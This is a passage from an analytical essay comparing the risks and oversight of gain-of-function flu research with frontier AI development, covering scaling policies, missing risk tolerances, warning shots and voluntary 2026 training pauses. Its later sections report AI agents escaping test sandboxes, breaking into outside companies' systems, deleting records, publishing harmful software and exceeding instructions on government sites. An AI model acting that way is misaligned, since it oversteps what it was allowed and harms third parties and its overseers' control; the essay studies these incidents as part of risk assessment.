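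The first reason mattered most for H5N1. Selgelid summarizes an argument by Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale that only the ferret studies could show with certainty that the virus could adapt to mammals. They added that the benefits of new knowledge may take a long time to appear, which is a poor reason to count them as zero.

The results also reached the people who monitor flu. *Back to the Future* (2018), a review of lessons from the 1918 pandemic, describes how the WHO's surveillance network uses such findings to assess risk quickly when a worrying virus turns up in animals or crosses into people. Fears and ter Meulen (2015), in *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?*, argue that it is vital to fill the gaps in our knowledge because we can't predict which flu virus will cause the next pandemic. There is a real need for this knowledge. By November 2024 the WHO had recorded 939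 human cases of H5N1 since 2003, nearly half of them fatal, and the virus had spread to American dairy cattle.

The best example of a practical benefit comes from Cambodia. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts from the WHO's network meet twice a year to choose which "candidate vaccine viruses" to prepare. These are safe versions of dangerous strains that manufacturers can use to start production. Each one takes a lot of laboratory work, so the network can't prepare them all.

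In 2013 Cambodia had 26 human cases of H5N1, after 11 in the previous eight years. The viruses carried several mutations that experiments had linked to better attachment to mammalian cells, and some carried mutations from Kawaoka's ferret study. Experts gave one of these strains priority over vaccine candidates from other branches of the H5N1 family. Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, many of whom worked in the laboratories that prepare these vaccines, write that without the experimental findings there would have been no reason to choose that strain. They said they weren't taking a side in the debate.

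### Did the benefits appear?

Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) looked at the Cambodian case again in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* and were more skeptical. A matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to make, so it would have come too late for the peak of an epidemic. The early warning may have saved about a month. Investigators later found that the virus hadn't spread between people, and that the mutations had arisen in patients after infection, not in poultry. Nobody can prove whether the response prevented a pandemic.

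The experts also had other reasons to want a new vaccine strain. Schultz-Cherry and colleagues mention that cases had risen and that the virus had changed enough to weaken the match with existing candidates. The experiments affected which strain the experts chose and how soon they prepared it, but the experts probably would have prepared a similar strain anyway.

A month could still be valuable. There have been four flu pandemics in roughly a century, or about a 4% chance each year. Suppose a vaccine that arrived a month earlier would save a million lives in a pandemic, and that the research identified the right strain one time in ten. The benefit would be

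0.04 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 lives a year.

On these figures, which are only illustrative, a modest head start might justify the risk of roughly 400 to 6,500 expected deaths a year from 14 very careful laboratories, but it wouldn't justify 28,000.

The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that scientists have never identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. Prediction is difficult partly because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When researchers put mutations from the ferret studies into more recent H5N1 strains, the expected change didn't appear. Another mutation, thought to be a danger sign, caused alarm when it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, but it made that virus neither more harmful nor more contagious.

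Surveillance was also too slow to make much use of the findings. Lipsitch and Galvani found that most H5N1 gene sequences in the main US database were more than eight months old when they became public. Better evidence did not always lead to action, either. H7N9 had already infected people and spread between ferrets, but most live bird markets in China stayed open.

Imperiale and Casadevall replied that if results in ferrets are a poor guide to people, then critics should worry less about the risk too. This is partly fair, but the findings can help surveillance only if they apply to other strains in nature, whereas an accident could be dangerous even if only the laboratory strain is.

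The value of proof is also open to doubt. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that responsible governments should already have been preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, and some were stockpiling vaccines before the experiments. The two saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations. Some experts remained unconvinced because results in ferrets may not apply to humans.

Undark's 2024 inquiry found that supporters and critics of the H5N1 research still disagreed about its benefits. An NIH spokesperson said that the research had shown which mutations pose a greater threat to humans, and Sutton said that scientists now prioritize strains with such mutations for vaccine development. Lipsitch said that the research had provided nothing new for fighting H5N1 in people. Undark concluded that it is hard to find definitive evidence that knowing about these mutations will help predict or prevent a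 pandemic.

A funder who justified the risk by the lives the research would save has little evidence so far that it has saved any. This doesn't prove that the research failed, because few laboratories have done it, pandemics are rare, and a prevented pandemic would leave little evidence.

### What else could the money have bought?

Lipsitch and Inglesby suggest comparing two programs with the same budget, one that includes pathogen enhancement and one that spends that share on safer research, surveillance and vaccines. Because the money and scientists could be used elsewhere, only the additional benefit of the first program over the second counts as a benefit of enhancement.

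Suppose enhancement experiments would save 1,000 lives a year, and the same money would save 900 if spent on better vaccines. The experiments would then save only 100 more lives a year than the vaccines, and those 100 would have to justify the whole risk. If the vaccines would save 1,100, the experiments would have no net benefit to weigh against the risk.

Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that basic research has benefits nobody can foresee. But the research that would replace pathogen enhancement has such benefits too, so they are not in themselves a reason to choose enhancement.

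Lipsitch and Galvani list alternatives such as studies of single viral proteins, comparisons of existing gene sequences, faster vaccine production and a universal flu vaccine. Many of these cost less per strain, so scientists could study more strains. A universal vaccine would work without scientists having to guess the next pandemic strain.

H7N9 offers some support. The virus infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600 between 2013 and 2017, and cases dwindled after China vaccinated its chickens. This is only one example, and the vaccination campaign wasn't competing with ferret research for the same money. But it shows that an ordinary public health measure can remove a threat without anyone knowing which mutations would make the virus more dangerous.

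Alternatives can't answer every question. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually require studying whole viruses. Sutton's substitute experiments with the weakened H7N9 strain identified some mutations with effects in cells, but he told Undark that he still doesn't know whether those mutations would make the virus spread between animals.

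Lipsitch wanted a stricter criterion for P3CO, under which the experiment could be justified only if no safer research would bring the same public health benefit. Imperiale, who has often defended the field, told Undark that researchers should ask whether they really need to do an experiment like this. He took the small number of such experiments as a sign that the answer is usually no.

### How much can one infer?

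People who approve a project show that they will tolerate at least as much risk as they believe it carries. HHS approved two projects in 2018, but the approvals alone don't show how risky the reviewers believed they were. Suppose each project counts as one laboratory. If the reviewers believed the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, they accepted about a 1 in 500 chance of a pandemic each year. If they thought both laboratories were as safe as Fouchier said his was, they accepted a chance of about 1 in 17 billion.

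The bound applies to HHS and to NIH, which made the final decision, but not to the public, other governments or the laboratories' neighbors. The larger totals for 14 laboratories or for the whole world combine risks that many separate institutions allowed, and nobody has shown that any one of them would have accepted the combined risk.

Only a refusal can set an upper bound on the risk that officials would accept, and the refusals are hard to use. NIH turned down Sutton's experiment with full-strength H7N9 but allowed the weakened strain. If NIH based that decision on risk, its limit was between the risks of the two experiments, but no one has published an estimate of either. HHS rejected the COVID-19 proposal in 2024 partly because the review had taken so long. The 2026 ban is the broadest refusal, but it depends on what an experiment might create and sets no threshold for the probability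 of an escape. Given a guess about what HHS's reviewers believed in 2018, one can estimate the least risk that HHS accepted that year, but there is no comparable way to estimate the most it would have accepted.

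## What has the case been taken to show about AI development?

### Safety levels borrowed from biosafety

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, a set of rules for handling the most serious dangers of its own models. Anthropic (2023) worried that people might misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or that a model might cause destruction by acting on its own. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US biosafety levels. It tied each level to a capability threshold and required stricter precautions for more capable models.

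Anthropic's AI policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels and shares one of their weaknesses. A biosafety level specifies a laboratory's precautions, but not how often they may fail. This is partly why Canada and the Netherlands could choose different levels for much the same H5N1 viruses without either stating what risk it would accept. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels", but it did not define "acceptable" as a probability.

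The idea spread anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and notes that these served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic has since made the levels less prominent. The main text of *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.0* (2026) is about a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and the levels appear in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps this arrangement. The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was to blame for this. GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow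 in practice.

The new version also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Biosafety levels have no real counterpart, since a laboratory isn't supposed to relax its containment because another is careless. But Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Critics of P3CO had wanted something similar, because NIH decided which of its own proposals to refer for review.

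### Building dangerous AI in order to study it

Some AI research resembles pathogen enhancement more directly. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that researchers who deliberately train a harmful AI system to study its risks could create new dangers, and compare this to gain-of-function research. Researchers would train such a system for much the same reason that others did the ferret studies, to learn what a threat would look like before it appears by itself.

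The comparison fits some kinds of AI safety research better than others. Testing what an existing model can do is more like describing a virus found in nature, which Lipsitch and Galvani didn't think needed extra scrutiny. Training a model to deceive people is more like enhancing a virus. But tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

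P3CO's fourth criterion, that no safer method could answer the question equally well, would be sensible to apply to AI research. Researchers may be able to study a harmful trait in a small model that couldn't do much damage. The results might not apply to a larger model, though, just as Troy Sutton's work with a weakened H7N9 strain left him unsure what the full-strength virus would do.

### Would a disaster lead to good policy?

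Some people who worry about AI hope that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would persuade governments to act before a much larger one. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used pathogen research to argue that this was unlikely. He made the case on the forum LessWrong as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*:

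1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had a very loud warning about pandemics.
2. Banning gain-of-function research should be easy. Governments often pay for the laboratories, and by his account the only force behind the work was about half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might help.
3. AI will be much harder, because companies stand to make enormous profits and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
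4. Governments had still done almost nothing about the research. They will therefore probably fail on AI too, even after a warning.

Soares considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second was that advisers who took these risks seriously would be more senior by the time AI became dangerous. He had some sympathy for the second, but doubted that good advisers had much effect.

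Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Soares that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so a single failure is limited evidence. He suggested that the chance of getting governments to behave sensibly about AI was perhaps 10%. Another commenter gave the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example of success at a harder task, since many countries had strong reasons to want them. A third replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted to stop the spread and had power over smaller countries.

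Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg once looked into past bans and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples included chemical weapons, which aren't very effective in modern war, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which had good substitutes. By that rule, pathogen enhancement should be easy to ban and AI very hard, which is close to what Soares thought.

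Evan Hubinger hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behave, and Rohin Shah expected it to bring more work on making AI safe. Both work on AI safety, and neither had ever counted mainly on governments. Soares's evidence is about governments, so it has little bearing on either view.

Fabian Schimpf questioned whether COVID-19 had been a warning about laboratories, because if officials believed the virus came from animals, they had no particular reason to ban laboratory experiments. Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which would help against natural viruses too. He added that people would find it even harder to see an accident with an early AI system as a warning about a far more powerful one. Oliver Habryka expected people to explain such an accident away, for example by blaming one company's chief executive.

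A warning could also backfire. One commenter, Jacob Cannell, noted that governments did listen to physicists' warnings about atomic weapons, and then raced to build them.

Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen each estimated the chance that a warning shot would prevent an AI catastrophe. Lifland got about 0.7% by multiplying four guesses: a 75% chance of a warning shot, 50% that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, 35% that they have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Larsen got less than 6%. He thought a warning shot was less than 10% likely, but that it would have an 80% chance of shifting a lot of effort into safety, and that this effort would have a 70% chance of being enough. Both wrote quickly and called their figures rough, but both estimates imply that warning shots probably won't save us, though for different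 reasons.

### What the 2026 ban adds

When Soares wrote in October 2022, the US government, a major funder of pathogen enhancement, was still willing to fund it under P3CO. In July 2026, it barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so the claim that governments had done almost nothing is no longer true of the US.

This gives the optimists only limited support, because Soares was asking about global bans and there still isn't one. Even in the United States, companies and foundations can still pay for the research. Soares also wanted *sensible* policy, and the government chose its ban without a new estimate of the risk. Its earlier suspensions had affected tuberculosis research but, according to Richard Ebright, missed many of the experiments on dangerous viruses.

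The ban fits Schimpf's explanation quite well. By 2025 the people running the health agencies believed that gain-of-function research had caused COVID-19, although there was no decisive new evidence about its origin. Their belief about the cause seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths. An AI disaster with a disputed cause might therefore lead to little action until people with strong views about the cause came to power.

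The ban also came more than six years after the pandemic began, and AI changes much faster than that. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* on a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all 32 in six of ten attempts. A government that took six years to respond to an AI disaster might be writing rules for systems that were no longer in use.

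The 2014 funding pause is better evidence for the value of warning shots. The government halted new funding about four months after the first of three accidents at its own laboratories came to light, although none involved pathogen enhancement or started an outbreak. But scientists had been arguing about the ferret studies since 2011, so critics already had a proposal ready. The pause also had many exemptions and ended after three years. A small accident can evidently lead to quick action if the government controls the funding and someone has already argued for that action, but the action may not last.

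### The argument for acting earlier

Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, thinks the government should learn from how late it acted on gain-of-function research. Officials are now asking why they funded that research without adequate safeguards, he writes in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), and they should ask the same about AI before a disaster.

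Borelli calls the ban too extreme for AI. He instead proposes that companies be required to report AI accidents, that federal rules on cyber threats also cover systems companies use only internally, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He also thinks the United States may eventually need speed limits and brakes to "pace" AI development.

He assumes that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, which nobody has established. His argument doesn't depend on this, because it can make sense to prepare for an accident that hasn't happened yet. A bigger problem is that pathogen research did have safeguards, including the 2014 pause and P3CO. They were weak because they set no limit on the risk and relied on agencies to refer their own proposals. Early rules for AI could easily have the same faults.

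Accident reporting is his best-supported proposal. We can estimate US laboratory infection rates only because the law requires laboratories to report accidents with select agents. In Belgium, an anonymous survey found at least 25 unpublished infections for each published one. If AI companies can choose which accidents to disclose, estimates of AI risk will have a similar problem.

### Triggers without a stated risk

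Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have adopted rules that work much like P3CO. The rules describe a trigger, and when a model meets it, the company has to do something, such as add safeguards. Here are some of the triggers for biological risks, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, next to P3CO's:

| Rule | Trigger | What the trigger leaves open |
|---|---|---|
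| P3CO | Officials reasonably anticipate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | How likely a pandemic may be |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | How likely an attack may be |
| Google DeepMind | The model's help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |

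Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. None of the 12 stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented a process for setting one. A few companies had half of what they needed:

- OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability that it would accept.
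- xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but had no tolerance for losing control of its models.
- Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly set no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals.

Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. They may be a bit harsh, since the criteria come from a framework that one of the assessors helped write and that draws on mature industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors also scored only what companies had written down. A company could have a private limit on the risk, but outsiders couldn't hold it to one they had never seen. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

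In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies were using capability thresholds in place of limits on risk. Under US aviation rules, by contrast, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The regulator sets that figure, not the airlines or manufacturers.

Judging an AI model's risk by its capabilities alone leaves out who can use it and what defenses exist. The 2026 ban on gain-of-function research similarly leaves out how likely a pathogen is to escape.

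Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately, as HHS did each proposal, without a rule for the total risk. Some compare a new model's risk with that of existing models, including competitors'. Ziosi and colleagues warn that overall risk can then rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, these small increases could make the tenth new model about 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

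A trigger can be precise without specifying how much risk is acceptable. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's trigger is a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. Outsiders could at least try to measure these, but neither company says what probability of catastrophe would make it stop.

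Vague triggers cause a more immediate problem. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its upper biological threshold, read literally, would already apply to many models. The company thought the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind and expected to revise it. Officials will face the same difficulty when they decide what counts as a "substantial risk" under the gain-of-function ban.

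Companies with different triggers may also respond differently to the same danger. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk and introduced extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require any precautions on those grounds. Anthropic may still have taken some.

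Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate how much harm the cyber triggers allow. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of additional damage a year. Their benchmark was $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophe, though the law applies it to a single incident. To stay below the benchmark, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

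They chose many of the inputs themselves, and their starting figure for worldwide cybercrime could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They also counted no benefit from AI that helps defenders. But even with the lowest starting figure, the extra damage would be about $14 billion, so the result for public access doesn't depend on the exact number.

There have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so there was no record against which to check estimates of their chance of success or the number of deaths. Pathogen research has at least some accident records, but experts who used them still disagreed by a factor of millions.

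### Can we convert the laboratory risk into a limit for AI?

Since AI companies haven't stated a limit, one might try to borrow the risk that governments allowed from pathogen research. The simplest method is to find the chance of killing everyone that gives the same number of expected deaths:

yearly chance = expected deaths per year ÷ 8.2 billion people

For example, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for 14 laboratories is 22 million expected deaths a year. Dividing this by 8.2 billion gives about 1 in 370. The other estimates from earlier give much smaller chances:

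| Estimate for 14 laboratories | Expected deaths per year | Equivalent yearly chance that AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, highest | 22 million | 1 in 370 |
| Klotz, highest | 120,000 | 1 in 68,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest | 28,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
| Very careful laboratories | 400 to 6,500 | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Fouchier | Less than 0.7 | Less than 1 in 12 billion |

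The range, from about 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 400 a year, is too wide to be much use as a limit. If an AI company showed that its work had a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone each year, or 8,200 expected deaths, that risk would be acceptable by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, slightly too high by the standard of very careful laboratories, and thousands of times too high by Fouchier's.

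Taking a middle value wouldn't fix this, because the range is wide due to experts disagreeing about how dangerous the laboratories are, not governments stating different tolerances. Another very low estimate would move the middle value even if no government had changed its mind.

None of these figures can serve as a maximum either, because continued funding shows at best the least risk that a government would accept.

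It matters who gets the allowance, too. The figures in the table are for 14 laboratories together, so the equivalent would be a limit for the whole AI industry. If each of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment took a separate 1 in 400 chance, the combined risk would be

1 − (1 − 1/400)^12 ≈ 3% a year.

Finally, the conversion counts only the deaths of people alive today. Someone who cares mostly about future generations would instead compare the chances of extinction from pathogen research and from AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed that 1 in 10,000 severe pandemics would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. Combined with Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the chance of a pandemic, 1.4% a year, this gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 700,000, compared with 1 in 370 under the conversion. Fouchier's figure falls to less than 1 in 24 trillion,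 so the range is about as wide as before.

The conversion can still help people check whether their views are consistent. Someone who believes Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, and still thinks governments were right to fund the research, has accepted 28,000 expected deaths a year in return for its benefits. They can't reject a 1 in 1 million yearly risk of extinction from AI just because 8,200 expected deaths a year is too many. They would need another reason, such as that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many pandemics, or that AI's benefits are smaller. This doesn't apply to someone who supported the research because they believed Fouchier's estimate, since they accepted at most one expected death a year.

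## Where do AI development and pathogen research differ?

Dividing expected deaths by the world's population treats a pandemic and an AI catastrophe as the same kind of risk at different scales. There are several reasons to doubt that they are, and not all of them shift the comparison in the same direction.

### Evidence

An estimate of laboratory risk can at least start with a count, such as 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. Epidemiologists also know roughly how one infection becomes an outbreak. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened and experts don't agree on the steps that would lead to one. Ziosi and colleagues attribute "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on frontier AI to the pace of technical change.

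The lack of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT came out about four years ago, so the 3/*n* rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier allows a rate of up to 0.75 catastrophes a year, or a yearly chance of

1 − e^(−0.75) ≈ 53%.

This shows only that four years is too short a record to rule out much, and it doesn't estimate the risk. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones people used for most of that time.

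A lack of evidence calls for more caution if your best guess of the risk is tiny, as with the lowest laboratory estimates. But if your best guess is 20%, the true risk could be much higher or much lower. So the missing evidence makes very low estimates of AI risk less reassuring, but it doesn't support very high ones.

### Severity

A 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 82 million people comes to 820,000 expected deaths a year. So does a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion of us. But after the pandemic, 99% of people would still be alive, and they could rebuild, find out what went wrong and ban the research that caused it. Governments have made pathogen rules largely by reacting to accidents, which nobody could do after extinction.

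A risk limit borrowed from laboratories is probably too lax for the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody would be left to change course. This matters even to people who don't care about future generations, though it matters more to those who do. The limit fits smaller AI disasters better, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

### Exposure

An enhanced virus is supposed to stay in the laboratory, whereas an AI model is usually built for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and that the company planned to make it available soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking skills.

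The laboratory formula starts with the small chance that a virus escapes, so it doesn't apply to AI models that developers release deliberately. Their release is certain, and safety depends on how they behave and on the safeguards around them. The vaccine trial that may have caused the 1977 flu is a closer comparison, because the exposure there would also have been deliberate.

One advantage of an AI model over a virus is that a company can withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available again, according to Fortune (2026). But nobody can withdraw a model that anyone is free to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026)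 cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### Benefits and money

Pathogen enhancement is a tiny field with few proven benefits, while AI is already a large industry. Anthropic's first share offering, in November 2026, raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is about six times what the US government expected to spend on all its health security programs in 2017.

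The possible benefits of AI are larger too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, AI could justify a larger risk than flu experiments could.

The money itself is a poor measure of this. Sales show what a product is worth to its buyers, and leave out the danger to everyone else. Also, the practical choice is often between faster and slower development, so the relevant benefit is only what a delay would cost. Suppose AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year, and a one-year pause would put this off by a year. Counting only people alive today, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than

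10 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 820.

Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should accept the pause if it removes at least one-eightieth of the risk, while someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 should refuse it even if it would remove all of the risk.

### Who can stop the work?

The US government could halt flu experiments in 2014 because it was paying for them. It cannot stop OpenAI or Anthropic by withholding funding, because they get their money mainly from customers and investors. The government has other tools, as the export controls show, but President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

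Most of the halts in 2026 were therefore voluntary. They began after an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped a controlled test and broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into other organizations' systems.

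The pauses affected different stages of development. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Developer | What it paused | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
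| Anthropic, after the July incident | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | New monitoring in place, and outside testers committed to safer practices |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI "confident" that it had additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

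In each case the company chose the condition and decides when it has met it. None of the conditions includes a probability of disaster.

The conditions had substance, though. Before OpenAI ended its September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI closed those routes. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings three weeks after training resumed (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

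Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk training environments were still paused until someone could check them by hand, and others until they had better monitoring software. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop. Anthropic had quietly paused some of its own training, though, so the two companies differed less than they appeared to.

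Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep up with their capabilities, though it reserved the right to revise that commitment if other developers didn't make similar ones. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor.

The November delay is the hardest to check. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because the company had reported a delay to investors in a legal filing, where a false statement would be risky.

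The best precedent in virology for these pauses is the 2012 moratorium rather than the 2014 funding pause, because the flu scientists declared and ended the moratorium themselves. But the scientists waited for some governments to settle the safety conditions before ending it, while the AI companies had no official conditions to wait for.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with six technology companies. The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

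Each company that signed agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The outside auditor is probably the most useful of these, because the other three belong to the company. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. An auditor chosen by the company may hesitate to displease it.

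None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop, and no court can enforce the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." P3CO set no such level either, but it let the government withhold funding. The companies did agree that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

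### Were the incidents like laboratory escapes?

The incidents at Anthropic resemble the CDC's 2014 accidents, when staff shipped live anthrax that they thought they had killed. An outside company built tests of the models' hacking skills and told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left the connection open. The July incident at OpenAI was more like a failure of containment, since the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. In both cases, the testers had deliberately switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

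An escaped virus copies itself, and the laboratory can't retrieve the copies. Anthropic's models, by contrast, acted on other people's computers over the internet while still running in the test, so they could do no more once the test ended. In the case that came closest to spreading, the model Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

The harm was limited. One Anthropic model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In separate incidents over the summer, its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites, but the agencies found no sign that the agents had accessed nonpublic information or damaged anything. None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury.

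### Can anyone compute a rate?

Anthropic's published figures give very different incident rates depending on which records are counted. It counts four incidents involving seven test runs, because one incident involved four runs of the same test. A search of about 141,000 test records found six of the seven runs, a rate of 1 in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious, a rate of 1 in 69 million.

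These rates describe nearly the same events but differ by a factor of about 3,000. As with the laboratory records, the rate depends on the choice of denominator. The 481 million records include much work in which a break-in was never likely, so 1 in 69 million is a poor estimate of the risk of a hacking test. Even the 141,000 are only runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have got online.

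A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model couldn't complete its task by permitted means. In Anthropic's simulations of this situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. If they do apply, the rate of incidents depends mostly on how often people set up tests badly. Human error was also the main source of laboratory risk in the Gryphon study.

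The count also appears to be incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August while gathering records for METR. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Calculating a rate from the 100 organizations that OpenAI notified would require knowing how much work its agents had done.

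Even a reliable incident rate would be only the first step in estimating the risk. Nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether a catastrophe would start with one.

### Do the likenesses matter more?

Someone could accept all these differences but argue that they affect only the size of the risk. In both fields, the people doing the work judge how dangerous it is, endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and have rivals who may carry on if they stop.

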